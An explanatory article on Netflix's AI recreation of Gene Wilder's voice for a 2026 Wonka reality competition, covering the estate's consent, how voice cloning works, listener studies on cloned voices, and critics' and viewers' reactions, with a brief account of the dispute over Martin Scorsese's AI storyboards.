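# Netflix's AI recreation of Gene Wilder's voice and the dispute over Martin Scorsese's AI storyboards

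## What did Netflix and Martin Scorsese do with AI?

In June 2026, two uses of generative AI drew protests in American film and television. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, sound or images. Netflix used it to recreate the voice of Gene Wilder, an actor who died in 2016, for *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*, a reality competition set in a life-size version of Willy Wonka's chocolate factory. The film director Martin Scorsese used it for storyboards, which are drawings that show, shot by shot, how a scene will look.

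The complaint about Scorsese came first, on 9 June, when the Art Directors Guild condemned him for promoting the AI image generator he uses for storyboards. The guild, Local 800 of the film and stage crew union IATSE, represents storyboard artists as well as art directors, illustrators and set designers.

Wilder's estate agreed to Netflix's recreation of his voice, but the guild's members never agreed to Scorsese's storyboards. The Netflix dispute is therefore mostly about who may give consent for a dead performer, while the Scorsese dispute is mostly about who gets to draw storyboards. The Wonka series also had a much longer history.

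| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Roald Dahl publishes *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* |
| 1971 | Wilder plays Willy Wonka in the first film of the book |
| 2016 | Wilder dies, aged 83 |
| 2021 | Netflix buys the Roald Dahl Story Company |
| 20 March 2025 | Netflix announces the competition and begins looking for contestants |
| Late 2025 | Contestants arrive at the set in Australia |
| 9 June 2026 | The Art Directors Guild condemns Scorsese |
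| 30 June 2026 | Netflix releases the trailer and announces the recreated voice |
| 23 September 2026 | The series has its premiere |
| 30 September 2026 | Netflix releases the two-part finale |

### Wilder, Wonka and Netflix

In Dahl's novel, a reclusive candy maker named Willy Wonka hides golden tickets in his chocolate bars, and the children who find them win a tour of his factory. Most of them get into trouble there because of their own greed or bad manners. Wilder played Wonka in *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*, which Mel Stuart directed from a screenplay by Dahl. The film disappointed at the box office but became popular later, according to The Daily Beast's *Wild Secrets Revealed From Netflix’s Bonkers New Wonka Show*.

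Wilder was a comic star beyond that one part. The television critic Matt Webb Mitovich writes that he became a "superfan" after seeing the Wonka film as a child, and hurried to the cinema for *Young Frankenstein*, *Blazing Saddles*, *Silver Streak* and *Stir Crazy* (*In 'Wonka's Golden Ticket,' AI Gene Wilder Isn't Just Creepy*, 2026). Netflix built its publicity on this kind of attachment. Its press release, reprinted in full in FilmInk's *Wonka's The Golden Ticket Opens Its Factory Gates on September 23*, presents the series as a celebration of the film's 55th anniversary.

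Netflix's rights to Wonka come from Roald Dahl's books. Eddy (2026), in *‘Wonka’s The Golden Ticket’ Is Moronic*, traces them to a 2018 agreement with the Roald Dahl Story Company that covered only animation. In 2021 Netflix acquired the whole catalogue, reportedly for about a billion dollars. It has since released *Matilda the Musical*, the animated film *The Twits* and a group of Wes Anderson shorts, one of which won an Oscar. Netflix went separately to Wilder's estate for his voice.

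Netflix could have used a living actor. Johnny Depp and Timothée Chalamet have played Wonka in films, and Taika Waititi voices him in *Charlie vs. the Chocolate Factory*, an animated feature that Netflix plans to release in 2027. Alison Holloway, one of the competition's two showrunners (the producers who run a series from day to day), described the choice as creative, saying her team felt that only Wilder could be the voice of Wonka. Stern (2026), in *Is That Really Gene Wilder's Voice in 'Wonka's The Golden Ticket'?*, relays her explanation from a Q&A that Netflix published with the series.

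### The competition

Fortune (2025) reported the first announcement, on 20 March 2025, when Netflix was calling the show simply *The Golden Ticket* and was planning a contest that would loosely follow the events of the novel. Eureka Productions, the company that makes *The Mole*, shot nine episodes of about 50 minutes each on the Gold Coast in Australia, with support from the national, state and city governments.

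Twelve people won golden tickets and each brought a partner, making 24 contestants. TheWrap's *Netflix Recreates Gene Wilder’s Voice With AI for ‘Willy Wonka’ Competition Series* mistakenly gave an early count of six pairs. The pairs included a mother and son, some high-school sweethearts and several lifelong friends. The Daily Beast found that the producers soon split them up. Since only one person can win, contestants may play against the partner they arrived with.

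The set has a chocolate waterfall, a river of 27,000 gallons (roughly 100,000 litres) and grass that visitors can eat. Some of the games test strength or memory, while others depend on whom a player is willing to betray. Netflix's viewer guide, *Wonka's The Golden Ticket Opens the Chocolate Factory for New Competition Series* (2026), describes one group of games, set in "Wonkavision 2.0", a copy of the white television studio in the 1971 film. These games parody American game shows, with titles such as "Wheel of Misfortune" and "Steal or no Steal", and the television presenters Howie Mandel, Nick Cannon and Wayne Brady host them as holograms. Contestants seem to vanish from one set and turn up on another. The magician Adam Mada, who helped design the effect, says it involves no camera tricks or editing.

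The prize is "a lifetime supply of money", a play on the lifetime supply of chocolate in the story. It pays $3 million over 30 years, or $100,000 a year if the instalments are equal. A jury of eliminated players chose the winner, Gabrielle Wright, a 22-year-old DJ from Orlando. Wehniainen (2026), in *Gabrielle Wright’s Sweet Victory*, reports that Wright didn't learn the size of the prize until arriving on set.

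One member of the 1971 cast, Rusty Goffe, chose to come out of retirement and appear in person. He again plays an Oompa Loompa, one of Wonka's small factory workers, and Netflix says his son Ben joined him. Goffe leads contestants into the chocolate room, and in one game they have to pick the right portrait of him from a gallery.

### The recreated voice

Netflix recreated Wilder's voice, though the phrase "Bring Him Back" in the headline of Stern's article could suggest that Wilder himself appears in the series. Netflix's press release and viewer guide both describe a recreated voice. Neither mentions a computer-made face or body, photographs of Wilder, or clips from the 1971 film, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the episodes contain none of these.

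The technique is called voice cloning. It involves building a model from recordings of one person so that it can produce new speech in that person's voice, including sentences the person never spoke. Laws and union contracts use a broader term, "digital replica", for a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness. Netflix has a digital replica of Wilder's voice but has not announced one of his appearance.

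The series has no ordinary host, so Wonka's recreated voice guides the contestants through the factory. Boyd (2026), in *Why Wonka's The Golden Ticket recreated Gene Wilder's voice with AI*, calls him the show's "omniscient narrator", who explains the rules of the games. The Daily Beast quotes a typical line: "The losing team will say goodbye to anyone still trapped on their side." That game did not exist in 1971, so the line could not have come from the film's soundtrack. The trailer also needed new lines. According to Radio Royal, the voice warns in the trailer that contestants who fail will "say a most unfortunate goodbye".

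Netflix recreated Wilder's voice with ElevenLabs, a company whose software generates speech. Engadget's *Netflix used AI to put Gene Wilder's voice into a new reality* and Den of Geek's *Netflix Facing Wonka Reality Show Backlash After Using AI* both name the company, and the Den of Geek article credits the trade publication Deadline. According to Den of Geek, ElevenLabs also has an agreement to recreate the voice and likeness of the late Marvel Comics writer Stan Lee for audiobooks and other projects.

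The press release of 30 June mentions neither ElevenLabs nor AI. It uses the word "recreated", which could equally describe the work of a good human impressionist. Readers soon learned from the press how Netflix had done it. TheWrap put AI in its headline when it covered the trailer.

At the time of the premiere, Stern reported that Karen B. Wilder, the actor's widow, had given the production access to her collection of his old recordings and audiobooks to help it capture his humour, tone and delivery. Emer Harkin, the other showrunner, said the team had weighed every sentence and turn of phrase, as well as the intonation. So people wrote and shaped Wonka's lines, and the software produced them in Wilder's voice. It is less clear whether the widow's recordings were used to train the AI model, as a reference for the people writing and directing the lines, or for both.

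It is also unclear how much of the voice people on set heard. Goffe told the BBC that hearing Wilder again was "magical" and that he sometimes thought the actor was standing behind him, a remark that LADbible's *Gene Wilder's family responds to backlash over his AI voice* (2026) repeats. Wright told Wehniainen that after the contest she kept hearing "Wonka radio" in her dreams. Both memories suggest that some version of Wonka's voice played during filming, but it may not have been the finished version that viewers heard in September.

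### What the estate said

Karen Wilder, who was married to Gene Wilder for 25 years, spoke for his estate, the people or body that hold his property and rights after his death.

Netflix addressed consent in one sentence of its press release, which said the voice "has been recreated with the consent of Mr. Wilder's estate". The guide for viewers repeats this in half a sentence. The release also describes the series as a tribute made in collaboration with the estate and the Roald Dahl Story Company.

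The release also includes a statement from Karen Wilder "on behalf of the Gene Wilder Estate". She said that people of all ages around the world still find joy, laughter and inspiration in her husband's performance more than fifty years later, and that he had a gift for bringing humour and wonder into their lives. She said the estate was "delighted" that the series celebrates "the warmth and imagination that he brought to the role" and introduces it to a new generation while honouring the fans who have cherished it for decades.

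Her statement praises the performance and welcomes the series, but it does not mention AI or the recreated voice. The explicit claim of consent comes from Netflix. There is little reason to doubt it, since she allowed Netflix to publish her statement in the release that announced the voice, and she lent the production her recordings.

Some later coverage blurred the date of the statement. On 23 September, LADbible ran a headline saying that Wilder's family had responded to the backlash over the series. The response in the article was Karen Wilder's June statement, made almost three months before anyone could watch an episode. It is evidence of what the estate thought of the project when it was announced, not of how the estate responded to criticism of the finished series.

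Neither the release nor the statement says that Wilder himself, who died in 2016, ever agreed to a use of this kind, and Boyd objected under her headline that "He never gave permission". The release also doesn't disclose any fee, how long Netflix may use the voice, or whether the company could give Wonka new lines in a second series.

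## How can software make a dead actor speak new lines?

Voice cloning works because software can separate the sound of a person's voice from the words they said. ElevenLabs, which recreated Gene Wilder's voice for Netflix, sells cloning as a routine service. A customer with less than two minutes of clear audio can have a usable clone almost immediately, but getting a good performance out of it is harder.

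### What the companies have disclosed

Netflix's press release didn't mention ElevenLabs, but Netflix named the company the same day, according to the Reuters report in DZRH News' *Netflix revives Gene Wilder's voice with AI for new 'Wonka' reality series* (2026). *Gene Wilder's AI-created voice features in Netflix's 'Wonka's The Golden Ticket'* (Weaver, 2026) credits ElevenLabs with the voice in the trailer. It isn't clear whether the company's staff also produced the lines for the nine episodes or the producers did that themselves with its software.

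The Q&A that Stern relayed is the fullest account of the work, but it leaves out most of the technical details. Netflix and the producers have not said which recordings served as training data, how many minutes of speech those contained, or whether the 1971 soundtrack was among them. They also haven't named the ElevenLabs model. The most important omission is whether a living performer spoke Wonka's lines first and the software only changed the voice, because that would settle who did the acting.

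ElevenLabs' higher-quality service lets customers clone only their own voice, even if someone else consents to being cloned. Customers have to read several lines aloud so that the system can compare their voice with the recordings they uploaded, according to ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning*. Wilder could not do this, which implies that his clone comes from a special arrangement outside the ordinary service.

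### ElevenLabs' catalogue of famous voices

ElevenLabs had been making arrangements with estates for about two years. Bloomberg's *With AI, Dead Celebrities Are Working Again* (2024) reported that the estates of Judy Garland, James Dean, Laurence Olivier and Burt Reynolds signed up to its "iconic voices" project in July 2024. Anyone with the company's Reader app could then hear *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow* read in an AI version of the voice of Dean, who died in 1955. Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland* noted that the voices were available only for individual listening inside the app.

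In November 2025, ElevenLabs opened a marketplace where businesses can license famous voices for advertisements and other work. AlternativeTo's *ElevenLabs launches a new "Iconic Marketplace" for licensing AI generated celebrity voices* (2025) reports 28 voices at launch, including those of Liza Minnelli, Mark Twain, Thomas Edison and Alan Turing. Michael Caine was one of the first major living stars to join. ElevenLabs acts as the go-between and handles the licences, and it admits only verified performers and rights holders, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, called the marketplace "a true breakthrough for ethical sourcing and licensing of celebrity content" in ElevenLabs' *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace*.

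Stan Lee's voice joined the catalogue in 2026. Landes reports in *Stan Lee 'Returns' As AI* that the deal includes a monthly book club. Netflix's announcement does not mention offering Wilder's voice to other customers in this way.

The voices in the catalogue differ in how much recorded speech is available to build them. Caine can record whatever the software needs. No recording of Twain or Turing speaking is known to survive, so their voices can't be clones in the sense used here and are presumably based on imitation or guesswork. Wilder left plenty of recordings, but no new ones can be made.

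### From old recordings to a cloned voice

The first step is to clean the actor's recordings, which often contain music, echo or other people talking. Separation software estimates which parts of the sound belong to the actor, so the result is approximate. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, a technical explainer, warns that separation becomes unreliable when voices overlap or sound alike, or when the actor speaks only in short bursts. Separation also leaves faint artefacts, which the clone can learn as part of the voice.

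ElevenLabs offers two ways to clone a voice from clean audio. Instant Voice Cloning leaves the company's general speech model unchanged and gives it the recording as a reference each time it generates a line. Professional Voice Cloning fine-tunes the model, training it further on one person's recordings to adjust its internal settings to that voice.

| | Instant Voice Cloning | Professional Voice Cloning |
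|---|---|---|
| Speech model | Stays the same and uses the recording as a reference | Trains further on the speaker's recordings |
| Recommended audio | 1 to 2 minutes | At least 30 minutes, ideally 2 to 3 hours |
| Usual time to create | Almost immediate | 3 to 6 hours |
| Main weakness | Unusual voices, and moods unlike the sample | Copies noise and other flaws in the recordings |

ElevenLabs' user guide *Voice cloning* describes the instant method as "an educated guess" based on voices the model was trained on. It often works well but can fail on a very distinctive voice. ElevenLabs recommends the professional method when a clone will represent a real person in a finished production, so that method is the more likely choice for Wilder, although Netflix hasn't confirmed it.

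### From a script to sound

ElevenLabs does not publish the design of its speech models, but Alibaba has published the design of its open model, CosyVoice 2. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used CosyVoice 2 to make some of the clones in a large listening study. The model dates from December 2024, and its 2025 successor, CosyVoice 3, keeps the same general layout and token rate. Some other systems go straight from tokens to sound, and many older ones did not use tokens.

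CosyVoice 2 needs a compact description of the speaker. A separate network reduces a reference recording to a vector, here a list of about two hundred numbers. In training, the network learned to give similar vectors to recordings of the same person and dissimilar vectors to recordings of different people. The whole list works like a set of coordinates that places each voice near others that resemble it, so no single number stands for huskiness or a New York accent.

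The script goes to a language model, the type of software that writes text in a chatbot. Here it produces speech tokens, which are codes for short slices of speech. CosyVoice 2 has 6,561 possible tokens, each covering a twenty-fifth of a second. The model picks them one at a time, based on the script and the tokens it has already picked. It can also take the reference recording as an example, so it tends to continue in a similar manner.

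Another network then turns the tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. This network also uses the speaker's vector, which gives the speech the timbre of that person's voice. Finally, a program called a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform, a series of numbers that a computer can play through a loudspeaker.

Black Country Radio's *Voice of Gene Wilder recreated by AI for new Wonka-themed Netflix series* quotes a line from the trailer: "The most extraordinary competition on Earth is about to begin." If the line lasts five seconds, CosyVoice 2 would have to produce 5 × 25 = 125 tokens, at 25 tokens per second. The later stages produce much more data.

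| Stage | Rate | Amount for a five-second line |
|---|---|---|
| Script | – | 10 words |
| Speech tokens | 25 per second | 125 tokens |
| Spectrogram | 50 frames per second | 250 frames |
| Waveform | 24,000 samples per second | 120,000 samples |

Ten words become 125 tokens, about a dozen per word, but the script determines very little about how those tokens are divided between words and pauses. A 0.4-second pause before "begin" would take ten tokens, and a drawn-out "extraordinary" would take several more than a brisk one. The model sets this timing as it picks the tokens, mostly by following common patterns in the speech it was trained on. A comic pause often works because it comes where people don't usually pause, so the model may leave it out.

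In a system like this one, most of the timing comes from the token stage and most of the vocal colour from the spectrogram stage, so either can be good when the other is bad. According to LADbible, Variety's reviewer described a similar mismatch in the Netflix series, writing that a computer can "ape Wilder's tone of voice" but can't yet "intuit comic timing".

### Who does the acting?

In text-to-speech, the process described so far, a person supplies a written line and the software generates the delivery. People can still shape the result by changing the punctuation or wording, choosing a different reference recording, generating the line many times and keeping the best version, or editing a pause by hand. ElevenLabs also gives users of its newest model, Eleven v4, a slider called Clone Strength. Low settings smooth the voice a little and allow more freedom in the delivery, while high settings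 keep the delivery closer to the original recordings. The company recommends 0% for most purposes and about 50% for voices with unusual traits.

In speech-to-speech conversion, a living performer says the line with the pauses, stresses and laughs that the scene needs. The software then changes the voice and keeps the delivery. CosyVoice 2 can do this without its language model. The system converts the performer's recording into tokens, 125 for a five-second line, and the later stages turn those tokens into speech using the other speaker's vector. The performer's pause before "begin" survives because its length comes from the recording.

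| | Text-to-speech | Speech-to-speech conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A written line | A performer's recording of the line |
| Source of the timing and emphasis | The model, steered by the people who write, select and edit | The performer |
| Source of the vocal tone | Recordings of the cloned person | Recordings of the cloned person |

ElevenLabs sells both voice conversion and text-to-speech tools. Emer Harkin said the Wonka team considered the intonation of every sentence, which could describe either method, since a director can coach an actor or reject one generated take after another. If the team used conversion, the series contains an uncredited actor's impression of Wilder, which software converted into his voice. If it used text-to-speech, no actor performed the part, and the comic delivery came from takes that a model generated and the producers selected.

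Wilder did not decide how Wonka should say the new lines in either case. His recordings may have influenced the delivery, especially if ElevenLabs fine-tuned a model on them, because the company says a clone will imitate a speaker's cadence, the length of the pauses and even the "uhms". But an actor also chooses when to depart from these habits.

### How engineers score a clone

Developers usually judge a clone by both listener ratings and automatic scores. Listeners hear short clips and rate how natural each one sounds, often from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. Collecting these ratings is slow and fairly expensive. The results also depend on what listeners are asked to attend to, and they are rarely asked whether a line was funny.

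One of the automatic scores measures how similar two voices are. A program computes a speaker vector for a real recording and another for the clone, then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

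Developers measure intelligibility separately, using the word error rate. A speech recogniser transcribes the clone's speech, and the developers count the words wrong, missed or added in the transcript, then divide the total by the number of words in the script. One wrong word in the ten-word trailer line gives an error rate of 10%.

Both automatic scores barely measure acting. The word error rate is zero for any reading that a machine can transcribe correctly, however flat. The speaker vector summarises a whole clip in one list of numbers and is designed to identify the person, so it should stay much the same whether they are joking or furious. A clone can therefore score very well on both even if it pauses in the wrong place.

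The cosine score isn't a perfect guide to identity either. Tang and Groh compared eleven speech models with human listeners' judgments of whether two recordings came from the same person. The best model accounted for 61% of the variation in those judgments that wasn't due to chance disagreement among listeners. A model's accuracy at identifying speakers was also a poor guide to how well it agreed with people. One model had a 12% error rate on the standard test of speaker identity, yet it matched human judgments as well as the leading models, whose error rates were below 2%.

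*Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) found a similar mismatch in clones of people with accents. After an adjustment for how much each person's voice varies naturally, the vector measures showed that accented speakers lost no more of their identity in cloning than other speakers did. But listeners rated the accented clones as less like their originals, and found them easier to understand than the real people. The software had probably smoothed away some features of the accent, which made the words clearer and the person harder to recognise. Wilder's accent is unlikely to have caused problems for an American speech model, but his delivery was odd enough that the same smoothing could make a clone sound less like him.

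### What listeners hear

A clone can pass for a human being without passing for a particular one, and the two abilities need separate tests.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues mainly tested whether clones sound human. They took recordings of 40 people from a speech database and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs' instant method, using about four minutes of audio per person. Fifty British residents heard one sentence from each of the 40 human voices and 40 clones. They rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded before learning that some were artificial. Then they rated how real each voice sounded, and finally judged whether it was human or AI-generated. A separate group of fifty did the same with 40 artificial voices that did not copy anyone.

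The clones could sound as real as the human voices, and listeners had trouble telling them apart. The clones did not sound more real than the human voices, though the researchers had thought they might, because some AI-generated faces look more real than photographs of actual faces. Listeners also found both kinds of artificial voice more dominant than the human ones.

The test conditions favoured the clones. The researchers regenerated clips with obvious faults and removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, including the human ones. The speakers were strangers to the listeners, aged 18 to 33, and read sentences such as a definition of a rainbow. But the team collected its data in October 2024, and ElevenLabs' models have improved since then, so the result probably understates how well the software can now produce a plain sentence in an unfamiliar voice.

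In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that participants correctly identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. When participants compared a clone with the real voice, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. Practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not make listeners better at detecting it.

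Voice clones did less well on identity in a study by Tang and Groh, which collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. In each trial, a listener heard two recordings and said whether they came from the same speaker. When one was real and the other was a clone of the same person, 41% of the answers were "different".

That figure looks damning until one sees how people did with real speech.

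| What listeners compared | Answers of "different people" |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 9% |
| Two real recordings of one person, made on different occasions | 31% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 41% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 74% |

People sound different from one day to the next, and listeners often mistake this for a change of speaker. The clones came from the same second recordings that gave the 31%, so cloning itself added about ten percentage points. Tang and Groh made the clones with a commercial system from another company, Cartesia, using clips that typically lasted about twelve seconds. A production with an estate's help could have hours of material. Even so, for about a quarter of the clones, most listeners thought they were hearing somebody else.

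These studies are an imperfect guide to Wilder, because many viewers of a Wonka show know his voice well. Tang and Groh used celebrities, but in 78% of trials the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four. People match unfamiliar voices by comparing their sounds, whereas recognising a familiar voice draws on long-term memory. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite suggests that familiarity makes people better at accepting two real recordings as the same person. A fan might therefore recognise a clone of Wilder more readily than someone who doesn't know his voice, and then notice its flaws sooner.

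There is less evidence on familiar voices, but it suggests the same. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) examined characters given the cloned voice of someone the audience knows. Participants often recognised the speaker, and the voice shaped what they expected of the character. But it did not transfer the speaker's personality to the character or reliably improve participants' ratings of the character. A famous voice may make a poor match more noticeable because listeners remember the original. Engadget's reporter reacted similarly to the Wonka trailer, agreeing that the voice sounds like Wilder's Wonka but finding it eerie over footage of the new set.

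### Why the 1971 film is difficult material

*Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* is the obvious source for Wonka's voice, but it doesn't meet most of ElevenLabs' rules for source audio. Wonka appears only after about 45 of the film's roughly 100 minutes. He shares the rest with the children, their parents and the Oompa Loompas, and sings for part of it. ElevenLabs accepts only spoken audio for professional clones, and Wonka's spoken lines probably total well under the recommended minimum of 30 minutes.

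The sound is also a problem because music and machinery run under much of the dialogue, people interrupt each other, and a large set adds echo. ElevenLabs warns that a clone will reproduce these sounds along with the voice, and that Eleven v4 copies flaws in a recording more faithfully than earlier models did. Separation software could remove most of the music but would introduce the artefacts described above. If a clean dialogue track from 1971 survives, the engineers could skip that step, though the echo would remain.

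Wilder's acting makes cloning his voice harder still. ElevenLabs tells customers to keep to one style, either animated or subdued, because a mixture can make the clone unstable. Wilder's Wonka depends on mixing them. He murmurs polite warnings that he doesn't mean, recites a poem on the boat ride until he is shrieking, and near the end flies into a rage at Charlie before turning gentle again. A model trained only on the quiet lines would have little basis for reproducing the rage. Even training on all the lines would provide at most a few minutes of each mood, all of it in character as Wonka, and no examples of Wilder explaining the rules of a game show.

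Audiobooks offer hours of one person speaking steadily into a good microphone, with no music or interruptions, which is close to what the software needs. But Wilder was 37 when he filmed the part and 71 when he published his memoir in 2005, so an audiobook from his years as an author would give the software an older man's voice. A clone also copies the speaking style of its samples, so it would sound like someone reading a book aloud.

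The production may have taken the sound of the voice from the clean recordings and used the film as a guide to the performance. A living actor who had studied the film could have supplied that performance through speech-to-speech conversion, or a producer could have created it by generating many takes with a text-to-speech program.

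## How did critics and viewers receive the recreated voice?

Most critics who wrote about the recreated voice disliked it, both when Netflix released the trailer on 30 June 2026 and when the series premiered on 23 September. Some objected to any use of a dead man's voice, while others thought the software had recreated it poorly. By September many of them also disliked the competition itself, regardless of the voice, but millions of people watched the series.

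A better clone might satisfy critics who think the voice sounds flat, but it wouldn't address the objection that Netflix shouldn't have recreated Wilder's voice at all.

### Reactions to the trailer

In June critics had only a trailer to judge, and several liked how it looked. Gizmodo's *Netflix Is Doing a Willy Wonka Reality Show* praised the "stunning" production design, but asked why the show needed Wilder's voice at all, adding that "it barely even sounds like him!" Lund (2026), in *Netflix's Use of AI Gene Wilder Attracts Negative Response*, also expected a fun, nostalgic series and thought the voice made it less appealing. Unlike Gizmodo, Lund heard a likeness to Wilder's sly and sometimes menacing Wonka, and objected mainly on principle, because the estate's permission might not make the recreation right.

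Lund also pointed out that ElevenLabs had recently faced similar criticism over an audiobook of *The Odyssey* narrated by an AI clone of Michael Caine's voice. Caine had licensed his voice himself, so some of the hostility seems to be towards voice cloning itself and would remain even if Wilder had signed a contract before he died.

Other writers made both complaints. In *Netflix ditches pure imagination, uses AI for its Willy Wonka reality show*, Cannon called the recreation "digital necromancy" and thought the voice sounded bored, with none of the wonder Wilder brought to the film.

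Cannon and Gizmodo's writer both suggested using a human impressionist instead, and Gizmodo's writer said Netflix could still pay the estate. An impressionist would also be imitating Wilder without his permission, so these two critics seem to object more to the software and the result than to hearing his Wonka again. If the production used speech-to-speech conversion, they may have been listening to an impressionist already.

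### Reviews of the voice in September

Netflix released seven of the nine episodes on 23 September, giving reviewers about six hours of the series to judge. The voice talks to the contestants throughout every episode, so its delivery mattered far more than it had in the trailer.

Mitovich's headline called the AI Wilder creepy and "also poorly done". The subheading said the series could have been a tribute, if an "ethically iffy" one, but dismissed the result as "lazy mimicry".

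Barry Levitt gave the harshest account of the delivery in The Daily Beast's *Netflix’s Ghoulish ‘Wonka’ Competition Is an Abomination*, writing that the voice deadpans every line, so that exciting moments sound exhausted and reflective ones sound lifeless. He too would have preferred an actor doing an impression. The headline of Robert Lloyd's Los Angeles Times review, which the Daily Herald also carried, likewise used the word "lifeless" (Lloyd (2026), in *‘Wonka’s the Golden Ticket’ resurrects Gene Wilder’s voice with AI*). Variety's reviewer, whom LADbible quotes, called the voice a "ghoulish misuse of AI" and faulted its comic timing.

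Levitt found only a deadpan, but Eddy noticed sinister chuckles, misleading instructions and an undercurrent of threat in the same episodes, all attempts at Wilder's devilish side. Eddy thought the unease was poorly executed and seemed more likely to repel fans of the film than to keep them watching.

Critics also disagreed about how much the voice resembles Wilder's. Gizmodo's writer heard little resemblance in June, whereas Lund heard some and Variety's reviewer accepted that a computer can copy his tone. But most of them found the delivery flat or badly judged. That fits how cloning works, since software can copy the sound of a voice more easily than an actor's timing.

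These critics all knew they were hearing a recreated voice, because Netflix had announced it months earlier and a notice about it appears early in the first episode. Someone who already finds the idea distasteful may be quicker to hear a flat line as proof that a machine can't act. A fairer test of the delivery would play Wonka's lines to listeners before telling them how Netflix made the voice. Lavan and colleagues took this approach when they asked people to rate cloned voices.

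### Complaints about the competition

Much of the September criticism had little to do with AI. In TV Guide's review, *Netflix's Willy Wonka Reality Show Chews Up and Spits Out Everything*, Surette wrote that the show's "biggest crime" was misunderstanding why families love the 1971 film. Surette objected to games that push players to betray each other, to contestants sobbing under stress, and to a challenge in which someone vomits. The Upcoming's *Wonka's the Golden Ticket* (2026) also compared the series to *Squid Game*, the Korean drama about deadly contests, and found it a charmless copy of the film.

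Reviewers disagreed about what was wrong with the games. Surette called the challenges sadistic, while Levitt complained that they were dull, citing tasks such as finding coins and spinning on the spot. Eddy thought viewers would recognise the alliances, scheming and confessional interviews from any recent reality competition. Eddy found the set impressive, but Levitt called the series the ugliest reality show on television and said the special effects were too poor for anyone to believe contestants were trapped inside giant gumballs.

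Writers at the entertainment site CinemaBlend were kinder. Joest (2026), in *I'm Enjoying Wonka's The Golden Ticket, But I Really Need To Talk*, liked the series but singled out the AI Wilder as a problem. After the finale, Tisdale (2026), in *Wonka's The Golden Ticket Needs Some Work, But There Are Three Things*, saw plenty of room for improvement but praised how the series told the winner's story.

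Joest's reaction is more useful evidence about the voice than a wholly negative review, because Joest was enjoying the series and still had a problem with the narrator. A critic who also hated the games and the effects might have hated the series with any narrator. Average review scores have the same weakness, since they mix opinions of the voice with opinions of everything else.

### Replies to the criticism

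Netflix answered the complaint about principle with a notice in the first episode that Wilder's estate had consented to the recreation, repeating the wording of the June press release. Consent seems to have softened some objections but not others. Eddy found the voice no easier to accept after reading the notice, and Levitt took it as a sign that the family was greedy, although Netflix has not disclosed any fee. In June, however, Gizmodo's writer had said that Karen Wilder's statement made the recreation "a little bit better".

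The family's "response" that LADbible reported on 23 September was that same June statement. In criticism published on the day of the premiere, *Netflix's new Wonka show uses an AI Gene Wilder voice* (Ring, 2026) also recalled that Wilder had disliked remakes of the film.

Rusty Goffe gave the warmest defence of the recreated voice. He acted with Wilder in 1971, so he knew the original far better than most reviewers did. He told the BBC that hearing Wilder's voice again was "perfect". But Goffe also appears in the series and is hardly a neutral judge. In the passage LADbible quotes, he moves straight from the voice to his memories of a kind and funny colleague, so some of his praise may be for Wilder rather than the clone.

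The showrunners came closest to answering the complaint about quality when they described the care they took over Wonka's lines, but that doesn't address the objection that the lines came out flat.

### Why angry posts don't measure opinion

News stories about the backlash relied heavily on social media. After the trailer came out, Den of Geek reported that criticism had spread quickly across several platforms and that a popular response was to quote Wonka's line "You lose! Good day, sir!" One person called the use of dead people's voices creepy. Jackson Rathbone, an actor from the *Twilight* films, rewrote the Oompa Loompa song to warn that companies will profit from people who die without signing a will. Den of Geek also quoted a supporter who said Karen Wilder's approval was "good enough for me".

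These posts show that some people felt strongly, but not how many. Furious viewers are more likely to post than viewers who barely noticed the narrator, and reporters tend to pick the most quotable posts. Suppose a million people watch a show and 10% of them hate the voice. If one in 100 of those people posts about it, and one in 10,000 of the others does, there will be 1,000 hostile posts and 90 others. About 92% of the posts would be hostile, though only 10% of viewers hated the voice.

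The same post can also appear in more than one round of coverage. Den of Geek quoted someone who was "so much angrier than I should be" because Wilder had never given permission. LADbible quoted the same post as evidence of the backlash on the day of the premiere, but it was almost three months old, and the person who wrote it could not have seen an episode at the time.

TechRadar's *‘Netflix are disgusting’*, an opinion piece by Rowan Davies, quoted a viewer's insult in its headline less than a day after the series came out. Many of the people posting by then had probably seen only one or two episodes, or just the trailer, though some may have watched all seven. Davies had expected since the first teasers that the series would go badly.

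A poll avoids much of this problem by sampling people at random, including those who would never post. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The wording still matters, because people may answer differently when asked whether companies should use AI to imitate dead actors than when also told that the actor's widow agreed. To find out whether people thought this particular voice was any good, the pollster would have to play it to them or find people who had watched the series.

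### How many people watched

Netflix's weekly viewing figures cover everyone who watched the series, not just those who posted about it. Netflix (2026) ranked the series second on its English-language TV list in its first week and fourth the week after.

| | 21–27 September | 28 September–4 October |
|---|---|---|
| Rank on the English-language TV list | 2 | 4 |
| Hours viewed | 28.3 million | 34.1 million |
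| Running time | 6.12 hours | 7.85 hours |
| Views | 4.6 million | 4.3 million |

Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours viewed by the running time, so 28.3 million hours of a 6.12-hour series count as 4.6 million views. Two people who each watch half the episodes count as one view, so probably more than 4.6 million people tried the series, though some may have stopped watching after a few minutes.

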